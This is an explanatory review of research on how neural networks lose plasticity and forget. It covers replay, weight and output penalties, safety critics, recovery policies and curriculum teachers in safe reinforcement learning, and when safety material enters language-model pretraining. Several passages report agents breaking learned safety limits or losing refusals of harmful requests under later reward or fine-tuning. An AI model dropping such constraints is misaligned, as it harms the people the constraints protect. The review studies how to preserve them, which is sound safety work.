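A reinforcement learner gathers its own data, so a bad start can affect what it experiences later. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that store their experiences in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. The earliest experiences are available longest, so the agent can train on them many more times than on recent ones. The paper defines "primacy bias" as the tendency to overfit these early experiences in a way that harms later learning.

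Researchers showed an extreme case with a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. After the robot had collected 100 data points, they updated its networks 100,000 times on those alone, then returned to normal training. The robot had not recovered after almost a million new experiences. No practical system would train this way, since a normal agent makes one update per step, but agents that made nine updates per step also did badly.

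Nikishin and colleagues tested whether an agent trained with nine updates per step performed poorly because its data was useless or because it could not learn from good data. They gave its data to a new agent with fresh random weights, which learned quickly and approached the best possible performance. The data had therefore been good enough, and the problem was in the first agent's weights.

To remedy this, they periodically reset some or all of the network's layers to random values while keeping the replay buffer. Scores fell after each reset and then recovered, in one task within a few thousand steps. With each method at its best settings, resets raised typical scores by about a quarter on 26 Atari games and by about a third for two methods on simulated robots. Resets made little difference on tasks where the agent already succeeded consistently.

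The stored data are essential to this recovery, and agents did much worse when the researchers also emptied the buffer. A full reset would erase bad habits, but also anything the trainer wanted the agent to keep, such as a safety rule. The agent would regain that rule only if it could relearn it from the buffer or the later rewards.

### Networks that stop learning well

A network can also become worse at learning anything new. Researchers call this loss of plasticity and distinguish it from catastrophic forgetting. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, a 2023 preprint, suggests that primacy bias could be one result of loss of plasticity.

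Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on a long series of equally difficult tasks. Each task was to tell apart two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, in images from a large collection. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

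In another test, a simulated ant learned to walk with a standard method called PPO. On a floor with constant friction, its performance improved for about three million training steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed in every attempt. Juliani and Ash (2024) note in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* that researchers had paid less attention to methods like PPO, which learn only from the agent's current behaviour.

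Many units in these networks had become dormant, meaning almost always inactive. A common kind of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If this happens for every example, the gradients of its incoming weights are also zero, and training can't make it active again. Learning in the two-path network stopped because no error was left, but these networks still have error, and part of each network no longer adjusts to reduce it.

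Dohare and colleagues found three methods that preserved plasticity in the image tasks with two kinds of object. L2 regularisation penalises large weights, and "shrink and perturb" combines that penalty with small random changes to the weights. Their own method, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny share of the least-used units at each step. For the ant, continual backpropagation with slight L2 regularisation worked best, because the penalty alone made the weights so small that the ant could not commit to a good way of walking.

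Language models lose plasticity too, but much less dramatically. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. The models trained on eight languages in turn, five billion tokens of each, for up to 48 cycles. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was new to it, and measured how quickly its error fell.

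Practice in other languages initially helped most of the models learn Vietnamese, but it eventually hurt all of them. The two smallest models got worse from the first cycle on, while one with 83 million weights got worse only after the seventh. The researchers restarted the learning rate's warm-up for every language and then held the rate constant, so a rate that had decayed too far can't explain the decline. The decline also appeared in the three smaller models they trained on all eight languages mixed together. They measured weight growth, dormant units and abnormal attention, but none of these consistently tracked the decline.

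Larger models held out longer. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted this formula, in which *P* is the number of weights and *T* is the number of five-billion-token blocks before the decline begins:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

A model ten times larger can train on about 6.7 times as many tokens before it declines. For a model with a billion weights, the formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens. This is close to a 2025 result from Springer and colleagues, who found that models of that size responded less well to fine-tuning if their pretraining had gone beyond two trillion tokens. The agreement could be partly luck, because a billion weights is well beyond the size of the largest model used to fit the formula, and the two studies trained their models differently.

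The measured changes were small. Even the largest model's early gain from practice in other languages was only a little over 1.5%, and differences in how much each language helped with Vietnamese often hid the later decline. A loss of plasticity this small would slow later training slightly but do little to stop it from changing a value the model had learned early.

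## Why does later learning overwrite earlier learning, and what limits the damage?

In catastrophic forgetting, a network learns new material easily but loses the old. This differs from loss of plasticity, which makes a network slow to learn. People usually forget more gradually than networks do, though *Continual Lifelong Learning with Neural Networks* (Parisi, Kemker and colleagues, 2018) cites Pallier and colleagues' study of Korean adoptees as a possible exception.

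### Two tasks that share a weight

A network with one weight, *w*, is enough to show the cause. Suppose the old task works best at *w* = 0 and the new one at *w* = 1:

old-task loss = ½ × 4 × w²

new-task loss = ½ × 1 × (w − 1)²

The numbers 4 and 1 are the weight's importance to each task, which sets how steeply the loss rises as the weight moves away from its best value. Training on the old task leaves *w* at 0. The gradient of the new loss is *w* − 1, so training on the new task raises *w* to 1, and the old-task loss climbs from 0 to 2. Because the old task doesn't appear in that gradient, training would still end at *w* = 1 if the weight's importance to the old task were 4,000.

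Parisi and colleagues call the general problem the stability-plasticity dilemma. A network has to be plastic enough to learn new material and stable enough to keep what it has already learned. A learning rate of zero would preserve everything the network knows but stop it from learning anything new. Retraining from scratch on all the data, old and new, avoids the dilemma but is very inefficient.

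The trade-off is less strict when a network has more weights than it needs. Suppose the new task requires two weights to add up to 1, while the old task still requires the first to be 0. Setting the first to 0 and the second to 1 satisfies both tasks, but plain training doesn't find this solution. The two weights have the same gradient, so they rise together from 0 to 0.5, which unnecessarily raises the old-task loss to 0.5.

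Language models can run out of spare capacity. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models on Spanish, with a penalty to protect their English. A model that had trained on 20 tokens per weight improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but one that had trained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. Among models that were equally good at predicting their pretraining text, the larger ones forgot less. But the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites a study of models with one to seven billion weights in which the larger models forgot more, so size alone does not reliably predict forgetting.

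### Replay

Replay mixes some earlier training data into later training, so the gradient still includes the old task. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny language model on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing their digits, sorting their digits, and adding with only the last three digits kept. With ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as the model learned each new one. The researchers then had the model generate its own examples of the earlier tasks before each new task began. Mixing these examples into the new training data eliminated the forgetting without storing any old data.

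They also tried this on an assistant model with a billion weights, whose original training data isn't public. They fine-tuned it to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. When they gave the model only the marker that opens a text, it produced passages much like pretraining data. Penalizing changes to its predictions for these passages removed almost all the forgetting. Ordinary next-word training on another model's pretraining data caused more forgetting than no replay, possibly because that text was also new to the model.

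Replay requires old data or a good imitation of it, extra computation for each training step, and a network with enough capacity for both tasks. It is easiest when the original data are open. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers replayed public data from the starting model's post-training, along with text the starting model had generated. Replay can still save time overall. A low learning rate also reduces forgetting, but Marek and colleagues found that halving an already low rate roughly doubles the number of steps needed, whereas replay let them use a high rate.

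### Freezing old parts and adding new ones

A trainer can freeze the weights that handle the old task and add new ones for the new task. Later training can't overwrite the frozen part, so the old skill stays intact as long as the network uses only that part for the old task. However, *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025) notes that this approach is hard to scale because the network grows with each new situation. The approach also requires a way to tell which part to use. Some researchers put a safety limit in a separate part, such as a safety critic, a network that estimates how risky an action is.

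Freezing a model's weights doesn't necessarily preserve its behaviour. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Removing the added weights restores the original model, but while they are in place they can change how it handles old tasks. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mathematical text, it learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. By contrast, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that LoRA, reinforcement learning and a large pretrained model together helped prevent forgetting in robot-control models.

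### A penalty on changing important weights

Coursey and colleagues give the formula for elastic weight consolidation, the penalty that Constantinescu and colleagues used to preserve a model's first language:

total loss = new-task loss + (λ/2) × sum of [importance × (weight − old weight)²]

The importance of each weight is its Fisher information on the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the one-weight example with λ = 1, the total is ½(w − 1)² + ½ × 4 × w². Its gradient is (w − 1) + 4w, which is zero at *w* = 0.2. The old-task loss is then 0.08 instead of 2, and the new-task loss is 0.32 instead of 0. Other strengths give other compromises:

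| Penalty strength λ | Final weight | Old-task loss | New-task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 1.02 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.48 |

In the two-weight example, the penalty discourages changes to the first weight but leaves the second free to change, so training reaches the solution that suits both tasks.

Replaying the old task in full would also give 0.2, because the penalty is an exact copy of the old loss in this example. In a real network the penalty only approximates the old loss, and the approximation gets worse as the weights move further from their old values. Finding a good λ takes trial and error. Coursey and colleagues tried six values between 0.5 and 100 on a simulated robot. All six reduced forgetting, but raising λ did not always reduce it further. The team also had to store a separate set of importance values for each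 task.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, use less computation to estimate which weights are important. Their method marks the weights that changed most during each task and penalises changing them later. They trained an image-and-text model on five tasks in sequence, including navigation, puzzles and financial charts. Its final accuracy averaged 67.3% across the five tasks, compared with 55.9% for the best standard method they tried. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2%, so most of the gain came from choosing which weights to protect.

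### A penalty on changing outputs

A trainer may care less about a network's weights than about what it does. An output penalty compares the probabilities that the earlier and current models give to each possible output, usually by their Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(old, new) = sum over outputs of old probability × log(old probability / new probability)

The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose the old model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time. If the new model refuses 80% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04 with natural logarithms. If it refuses half the time, the divergence is 0.37. Swapping the two models in the formula gives a different number, so researchers have to state which order they used.

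Luo and colleagues prove that a small divergence limits forgetting:

fall in average reward ≤ B × √(H × D / 2)

*B* is the range of possible rewards, *H* is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and *D* is the average divergence per token on the old task. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and answers have at most 100 tokens, a divergence of 0.0002 per token limits the fall to 0.1. With answers of up to 1,000 tokens, the same divergence allows a fall of up to 0.32.

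The guarantee applies only if the trainer measures the divergence on inputs from the old task. Common reinforcement learning methods for language models measure it on the new task's inputs, which are already available. When Luo and colleagues used a penalty of this kind, the models learned the new tasks less well, and their final accuracy did not consistently improve. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) keeps past prompts and replays them with the model's own answers instead of reference answers, which keeps the model's outputs close to its earlier ones without adding a term to the loss. Both replay and measuring divergence on the old task require the trainer to keep or recreate old inputs.

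### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Some training methods may protect old learning without an added penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared fine-tuning on examples from an outside source with on-policy reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on answers it has just written.

The researchers used both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on examples to teach a language model with three billion weights to solve mathematics problems, answer chemistry questions or use software tools, and to teach a robot-control model to pick up a can. In reinforcement learning, the reward depended only on success or failure, with no penalty for departing from the starting model. To measure forgetting, they tested the language model on unrelated benchmarks such as general knowledge and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. Because training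 settings affect how much each method learns and forgets, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss elsewhere, while fine-tuning on examples reached similar scores only by losing earlier abilities. The gap was widest in mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that a task often has many equally good solutions, and reinforcement learning finds one close to where the model started. They tested this on a small network that had learned to recognise digits and clothing. Its new task was to answer any picture of an even digit with any even digit, and any picture of an odd digit with any odd digit. Suppose that for a picture of a 4 the network initially answers "4" with probability 0.6, "2" with 0.1 and "7" with 0.3. The nearest perfect solution drops "7" and keeps "4" and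 "2" in the same proportion, at about 0.86 and 0.14. Training on examples that label every picture of an even digit "2" also leads to a perfect score, but it raises the probability of "2" from 0.1 to 1. The first solution's divergence from the starting network is 0.36 and the second's is 2.30.

In this experiment, the KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. When the researchers fine-tuned the network on labels calculated to give perfect accuracy with the least divergence, it forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. How far a model's outputs move from those of the starting model therefore seems to matter more than the training method. In the language models, divergence explained less of the variation in forgetting,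 at 71%.

Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning preserves more earlier learning than fine-tuning on examples because the model trains on its own answers, not because it also learns from its mistakes. A model trained only on its own correct answers retained about as much as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. A method that used wrong answers from another model did no better than fine-tuning on examples.

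Several studies from 2026 dispute this conclusion. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of the forgetting blamed on fine-tuning comes from aggressive settings. When they taught a seven-billion-weight model to use software tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered its score on the new task by one point but preserved nine points on earlier abilities. In the one setting where they also ran reinforcement learning, well-tuned fine-tuning matched it on the new task and lost essentially nothing. But on questions from the American bar exam, fine-tuning gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 elsewhere, while a method that trains on the model's own answers gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Poor tuning also doesn't obviously explain Shenfeld and colleagues' result, since they compared dozens of settings.

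Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, isolated the effect of which model writes the training answers. They trained small models to match a larger model's word probabilities on text written by either the small model or the large one. At the lower of two learning rates, average scores on other abilities changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, they fell by 11 to 14 points, and which model had written the text made little difference. The experiment did not include reinforcement learning, where the training signal also differs. Both studies could still fit Shenfeld and colleagues' finding about distance if small steps keep a model near its starting point, but they weaken the claim that training on the model's own answers is what matters.

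Distance may not be the full explanation either. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two methods moved a model almost equally far by another measure of distance, but the model kept 83% of its earlier performance with one method and 95% with the other. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why fine-tuning can do harm even when every example is correct. The model also learns the style of the examples, and in a simple mathematical model this shifts the boundary between right and wrong answers.

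Models trained with reinforcement learning also forget over a longer sequence of tasks. In Luo and colleagues' five-task experiment, average accuracy under GRPO, the algorithm that Shenfeld and colleagues used, fell from 59.3% just after training on each task to 48.5% after all five. With fine-tuning on examples, it fell about twice as much, from 62.8% to 40.3%. This is consistent with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

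### Why a rule is harder to protect than a skill

If a model forgets arithmetic while learning Spanish, the forgetting is a side effect, and a solution that keeps both skills usually exists. There may be no such solution for a lasting constraint and a later task, because the agent may earn the most reward by breaking the constraint. In the one-weight example, let *w* = 0 stand for keeping a rule and *w* = 1 for breaking it. If the new task's importance rises from 1 to 16 while λ stays at 1, the weight settles at 0.8 instead of 0.2, because a large enough reward for breaking the rule outweighs the penalty.

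According to Shenfeld and colleagues' theory, reinforcement learning finds the nearest solution among those that earn the full reward, which doesn't protect a rule if all of those solutions break it. A rule may still last if the agent never happens to break it during training, like the robot that never tries the stairs. An agent that breaks a rule once in a million answers has about a 10% chance of breaking it even once in 100,000 training answers. If it breaks the rule once in a thousand answers, it will do so about 100 times, and training can reinforce each of those answers.

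Weight penalties also depend on the inputs that the trainer used to measure importance. Suppose a weight has an importance of 4 on inputs where a safety rule applies and zero on all others. If the rule applies to one input in a thousand, the weight's average importance is 0.004, and with λ = 1 the new task moves the weight to 0.996, almost as far as it would with no penalty. Self-generated replay has a similar weakness, because a model that writes freely may seldom produce situations in which the rule matters. A trainer can add those situations, but only the ones they think of. A model could keep refusing every harmful request in a stored list and still comply with a new request of the same kind.

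A penalty on changing weights cannot preserve a rule the agent never learned. Coursey and colleagues trained a simulated running robot that lost a leg and regained it during training. The robot had a speed limit, but its reward depended on how far it ran, not on staying within the limit. Elastic weight consolidation helped it remember how to run, and with both legs it ran as fast as it could, ignoring the limit. It became much safer when the researchers reduced its reward whenever it exceeded the limit. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* and found that existing methods generally fail to respect safety limits and avoid forgetting at the same time.

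An average score can hide damage to a single rule. Joshi and colleagues tested nine kinds of earlier ability, including refusing harmful requests and resisting attempts to get around a model's safety training. One of their criteria allows the average to fall by two points. If the other eight scores hold steady, the refusal score could fall by 18 points and the average would still meet that criterion. Most of the losses they measured were in tasks where the model wrote an answer, including both safety tests, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. A trainer who wants to preserve a rule therefore has to test it separately, by letting the model act or write freely in situations where the rule applies.

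## Does a safety limit learned first hold while a reinforcement learner adapts?

When an agent is rewarded for breaking a rule, the reward directly changes the network that chooses its actions. A trainer can protect the rule by first teaching a separate network what is dangerous, then using that network to block actions while the agent learns a new task. Robotics researchers published several versions of this idea in 2020, and more recent work tests how well such limits hold when conditions change.

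### Reward under a bound on cost

Most of this research starts from a constrained decision problem. At each step the agent receives a reward and also a cost, such as 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. It has to solve this problem:

maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

If an episode ends at the first fall, the expected cost is the probability of falling, so a bound of d = 0.1 allows a fall in one episode out of ten. The bound applies only to the average, so a robot that never falls on carpet but falls half the time on ice still meets it if a fifth of its episodes are on ice.

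A common approach is to subtract a cost penalty from the reward and raise the penalty while the cost exceeds the limit d. The agent may exceed this limit many times before it finds a policy that meets it. The 2020 methods were designed to prevent these violations or move them to an earlier phase where they do little harm.

### A critic that vetoes actions

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a safety critic to estimate the chance that an action will lead to failure. It learns from labels that mark each state as a failure or not. In a failed state the risk is 1. In any other state it follows this rule:

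risk of an action = γ × average risk of the next action

The discount γ, 0.7 by default, gives later failures less weight. An action that leads immediately to a fall has a risk of 0.7, and one that makes a fall certain two steps later has a risk of 0.49.

The method has two phases. In the first, the robot practises an easier task where failures are tolerable, for instance in simulation. It tries actions whose estimated risk is just under a threshold, so that the critic learns where the boundary lies. In the second, the robot starts the new task with its practised policy, and training repeats these steps:

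1. The program draws several actions from the policy and discards those above the threshold, which is 0.1 by default.
2. It picks one of the remaining actions, favouring those the policy prefers. If none remain, it takes the least risky one.
3. Training adjusts the policy to earn the new reward, with a penalty for preferring risky actions. The critic stays as it was.

With these default settings, a fall that is certain but seven steps away has a risk of 0.7⁷, or about 0.08, and passes the filter. The critic's risk estimate becomes too high to pass one step later, which helps only if the robot can still avoid the fall.

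Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method in simulation. An agent crossing a narrow bridge between lava pits fell off in about 1% of its attempts while learning. A four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second had to learn to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, about a third as often as a robot without the critic. A five-fingered hand had to turn a cube further than before. It dropped the cube less often with this method than with any of the others, which included four earlier approaches to safety. However, ordinary training without a critic made the hand better at turning the cube.

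The researchers also proved that the chance of failure stays below the threshold throughout the second phase. The proof assumes that the critic is accurate, that a safe action always exists, and that the practice data cover every state and action the robot meets later. The proof therefore does not apply when the new task takes the robot into situations outside those data.

### Obeying a limit that is wrong

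Suppose the risk threshold is 0.10 and a robot trained on dry floors moves onto a wet one. The critic estimates a fast turn's risk of a fall at 0.05, but the true risk is 0.30. The filter therefore allows the turn, and the robot falls about 30 times in every 100 turns. Because the robot stayed within the learned limit every time, a study that measured only compliance would report that the limit held perfectly.

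Training on the new task can make this worse. If fast turns save time, the policy learns to make more of them, because the reward doesn't penalize them and the critic's risk estimate is too low to block them. Lowering the threshold to 0.04 would block the turn, but it would also block familiar actions whose true risk is 0.05.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a safety filter that judges actions by using a learned world model to predict their results. In one unfamiliar situation, the model predicted that the robot would enter a failure region and then jump to a safe place. Such optimistic predictions can make the filter allow even the kinds of failure it had learned to prevent.

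*SEVI* (2026) measures the problem in a critic like that of Srinivasan and colleagues. The score is the average of the critic's accuracy on safe runs and its accuracy on unsafe runs, so guessing would score 0.5. Under unfamiliar conditions, the critic scored 0.66 on block plucking and 0.58 on inserting a USB plug. A new critic that also estimates its own uncertainty did much better, scoring 0.80 and 0.74, but still made many errors.

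### A second policy for getting out of danger

A veto is of little use if the agent has no good alternative. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, therefore trained a recovery policy as well as a critic. The task policy proposes an action, and if the critic rates its risk above the threshold, the recovery policy takes over and acts to reduce the risk. The task policy trains only for reward. The program records the action it proposed with the outcome that followed, even when the recovery policy acted instead, so the task policy learns that dangerous proposals interrupt the task.

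The critic and the recovery policy first learn from recorded failures. For the navigation tasks, the researchers collected these failures by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. In a harder task, a simulated gripper had to lift a red block without toppling its neighbours. The data for this task contained 20,000 steps, including 363 violations, though 1,000 steps in total were enough for good performance.

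The team compared Recovery RL with five earlier safety methods, including that of Srinivasan and colleagues, by their ratio of successes to violations. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation, and three times as high on a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles.

The researchers also checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. In the block task, the version that planned with a learned model was in control in 98% of violations, so the critic had usually detected the danger, though perhaps too late. When a second arm moved through the workspace, the share fell to 27%. On the surgical robot, which used a simpler recovery policy, it was zero, meaning the critic never detected the danger before a violation.

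*Failure-Aware RL* (2026) applies the same division of labour to robots that handle real objects. A learned model predicts the risk of failure over the next few steps, and a recovery policy takes over if that risk is too high.

### A teacher who changes the supervision

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) used a teacher that moves the student to a safe state whenever the student enters one of a set of trigger states. If the trigger states completely surround the dangerous ones, the student can't reach danger during training, whatever it tries. Each rescue also counts against the student, so it learns not to depend on them.

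The teacher moves to the next kind of supervision when the student's average reward is high enough and the student needs few enough rescues. The teacher learns the sequence and these thresholds by trying them on one student after another. In a grid world with dangerous lakes, the best sequence began with rescues that put the student back one step, which let it explore far enough to find the goal, and then switched to rescues that sent it back to the start. Students trained only with one-step rescues stopped improving early because they relied on recoveries that the real task didn't allow. Students who were always sent back to the start didn't explore enough to reach the goal.

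In a simulated Moon landing, the teacher first kept students within a narrow funnel above the landing pad, then within a wider one:

| Supervision | Average failures during training | Failure rate without the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, then wide | 1.6 | 10.5% |
| Narrow only | 1.0 | 30.0% |
| Wide only | 3.4 | 17.6% |
| None | 1,228.8 | 7.9% |

The teacher prevented nearly all failures during training, but its students still failed about one landing in ten after it was removed. Students confined to the narrow funnel did worst, probably because they had seen little of the space around it. The students were not then trained on another task, so the experiment does not show whether their caution would have lasted.

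*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) trains cars to change lanes using a teacher whose influence changes continuously rather than in separate stages. That influence weakens as the student comes closer to meeting the safety bound and grows again when the risk rises. Lungarella and Berthouze's swinging robot similarly needed its joints frozen again after a disturbance.

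### Limits when the task keeps changing

Coursey and colleagues define safe continual reinforcement learning as maximising reward on the current task under two kinds of constraint. The agent's cost must stay within bounds on the current task and all earlier ones, and its reward on each earlier task must not fall by more than a set amount.

One of their tests, run in 2026, gave a simulated robot arm three jobs in turn, then repeated them: closing a tap, pushing a button and closing a drawer. A coffee mug stood in the way, and tilting it added to the cost. The results show how easily safety and competence come apart:

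| Method | Jobs completed | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 89% | 112,210 |
| Constrained policy optimisation, which limits cost at each update | 85% | 68,818 |
| Penalty for cost, plus protection of important weights | 14% | 25,014 |
| Penalty adjusted automatically to meet the bound | 1% | 18,057 |

The averages come from five runs and are imprecise, since the spread exceeded the average in every row except the third. Still, the two methods with the lowest cost rarely finished a job, which may explain their low cost, since an arm that barely reaches for the button is unlikely to knock over the mug.

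Under constrained policy optimisation, the safety cost jumped when the arm first switched from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug had not changed. Inexperience with the new movement could explain that jump. But the cost jumped again when the arm later returned to the button, which supports Coursey and colleagues' view that the agent had forgotten the safe behaviour it had learned.

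In the researchers' tests with damaged running robots, every method broke the speed limit more often just after a change. Combining a cost penalty with weight protection gave the lowest total cost on both robots, but the penalty stayed on during every task, so this result is not evidence that a limit learned early lasted. When the researchers removed the penalty and gave extra protection to weights linked with low-cost behaviour, the two-legged runner's cost was 6,294, close to the 6,423 under ordinary weight protection.

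Some limits hold during adaptation. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts each agent with a cautious policy and lets it keep learning in an environment that behaves differently. The agents met their safety constraints throughout learning in all the tasks tested. On a real robot, the method roughly doubled the starting policy's reward without breaking the constraint.

### Updating the critic or freezing it

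If the critic in the wet-floor example keeps learning, it can correct its mistake. Suppose its old estimate counts as much as 20 turns with one fall. After six more turns with two falls, the estimate rises to 3/26, or about 0.115, and the filter blocks the turn. The robot has to fall twice before this happens, which may be acceptable for a toy but not for a car.

Updating the critic corrects overconfidence better than it corrects excessive caution, because the robot never tests the actions it avoids. The robot's caution also means most new data come from safe situations, so the critic could become worse at recognizing danger. Thananjeyan and colleagues reduce this risk through a form of replay, storing the recorded failures together with new experience.

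In another test on the block task, the critic and recovery policy were frozen after the early training. This reduced performance much less than skipping the early training did, so most of the benefit came from that training. But the recorded failures came from the same task, so the frozen critic had little chance to become outdated.

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) compares freezing an agent's earlier safety knowledge with updating it on a new task where dangers occur in different places. Agents with frozen knowledge learned to meet the constraint sooner than agents that learned about danger from scratch, but performed worse in the end. Agents that updated their knowledge also met the constraint sooner than those that learned from scratch, and ended up performing about as well as them.

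A compromise is to keep the learned estimate but use it more cautiously when the world looks unfamiliar. The filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares its model's predictions with what the robot then observes. When the errors are large, it evaluates each action against the worst case in a wider range of possible situations. In the wet-floor example, the robot might detect that it was sliding further than predicted and slow down before it fell.

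If constraints can change arbitrarily from one round to the next, no update rule can guarantee that an agent's average violation and average shortfall in reward will both shrink to zero. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026), which studies agents that choose repeatedly from a fixed set of options, cites a 2009 proof of this.

### Policy, critic or fixed code

A limit stored only in the policy is the least protected, because training for the new reward changes the same weights. *SafeAdapt* (2026) finds a region of weight values within which the agent provably stays safe on its original task, then keeps all later updates inside that region. In two small grid worlds, it was the only method tested that preserved perfect safety on the original task, while elastic weight consolidation sometimes lost it. The proof requires checking every state that matters for safety,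 so it works only when the number of such states is finite. In larger grids, staying in the region could also make the new task harder to learn.

The new reward does not change a separate critic if the trainer freezes the critic or trains it only on failures. The critic's estimates will then continue to constrain the agent, but the guarantee depends on their accuracy. The critic can also protect exploration before the agent has learned anything about its task. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), a safety policy trained in advance takes most of the actions in the first episodes, because the new task policy still acts at random.

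Fixed code gives the firmest guarantee, but it covers fewer dangers. A speed limiter will keep a robot's commanded speed below a set maximum no matter what the robot learns, but it won't stop the robot from driving slowly off a ledge. Code that checks for more complicated dangers usually needs a model of how the world responds, and that model can be wrong. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) reports that a safety layer using a fixed model of the robot's movement did worse when the real movement differed from the model, and that a critic that judged the state and action directly held up better.

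A filter can still help where its formal guarantee no longer applies. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested diabetes-management agents on simulated changes in physiology. In these tests, a filter that predicts the effects of actions improved clinical safety without retraining. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) estimates hidden properties such as friction and mass while the agent acts, but notes that the method can give false confidence if conditions fall outside its assumptions.

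If engineers can bound the mismatch in advance, they can leave a margin for it. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) proves a minimum probability that a policy trained on a simplified model will stay safe for a set time on the full system. This minimum is higher when the full system's low-level controller follows the policy's commands closely. If the minimum is too low, engineers can train the policy under a stricter limit than the real system needs.

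## When in pretraining should a language model meet the values it is meant to keep?

A language model normally holds its values in the same weights as its grammar and general knowledge, so any later training can change them, whereas a robot's designers can keep a safety limit in a separate critic or in fixed code. Developers usually add values in post-training, after the model has been trained on nearly all the text it will see. Three experiments from 2026 introduced them during pretraining instead and compared different times to start, and their results seem to conflict.

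### Starting a fifth of the way in

Sam and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. Their safety material was the rewritten web passages and refusals described earlier, and one of two versions also included the marker that the SafeBeam filter checks for. They added this material at the start of pretraining, after 20%, after 60%, or never. Until they added it, each model trained only on text rated as safe. Values added late might be superficial and easy to remove, while adding them early might interfere with learning the language.

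The team measured how often each model complied with harmful requests after pretraining, after post-training, and after one pass through a set of school mathematics problems, a harmless kind of training that can still weaken refusals. They generated text both with standard sampling, which picks each new token from the model's ten most probable candidates, and with SafeBeam, which drops continuations that are likely, based on the model's own predictions, to lead to the marker.

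The safest starting point depended on the test:

| Test | Safest start, standard sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics training | 20% | 0% |
| Attacks tuned to each model | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

Before post-training, the model trained without the safety material was the least safe under standard sampling, so removing harmful text altogether worked less well than explaining it.

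SafeBeam relies on the link between the marker and harmful text, and an early start gives a model more training on that link. Sam and colleagues found evidence for this when they trained a simple classifier to tell safe passages from harmful ones using only a model's internal activity. The classifier did best when the material had started early, especially with the marker. Yet the models that separated harmful text most cleanly did not behave most safely under standard sampling, which suggests that a model can represent the difference without acting on it.

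Sam and colleagues suggest that a delayed start works because a model needs a stable grasp of language before it can absorb safety lessons, and because very early lessons may produce shallow rules of thumb. If early lessons do interfere with basic learning, the effect did not show up in tests of general ability. The earliest start averaged 37.2% across seven standard benchmarks, and the others averaged between 35.6% and 36.7%. Models with an early start also refused slightly fewer harmless requests under standard sampling, but a few more with SafeBeam.

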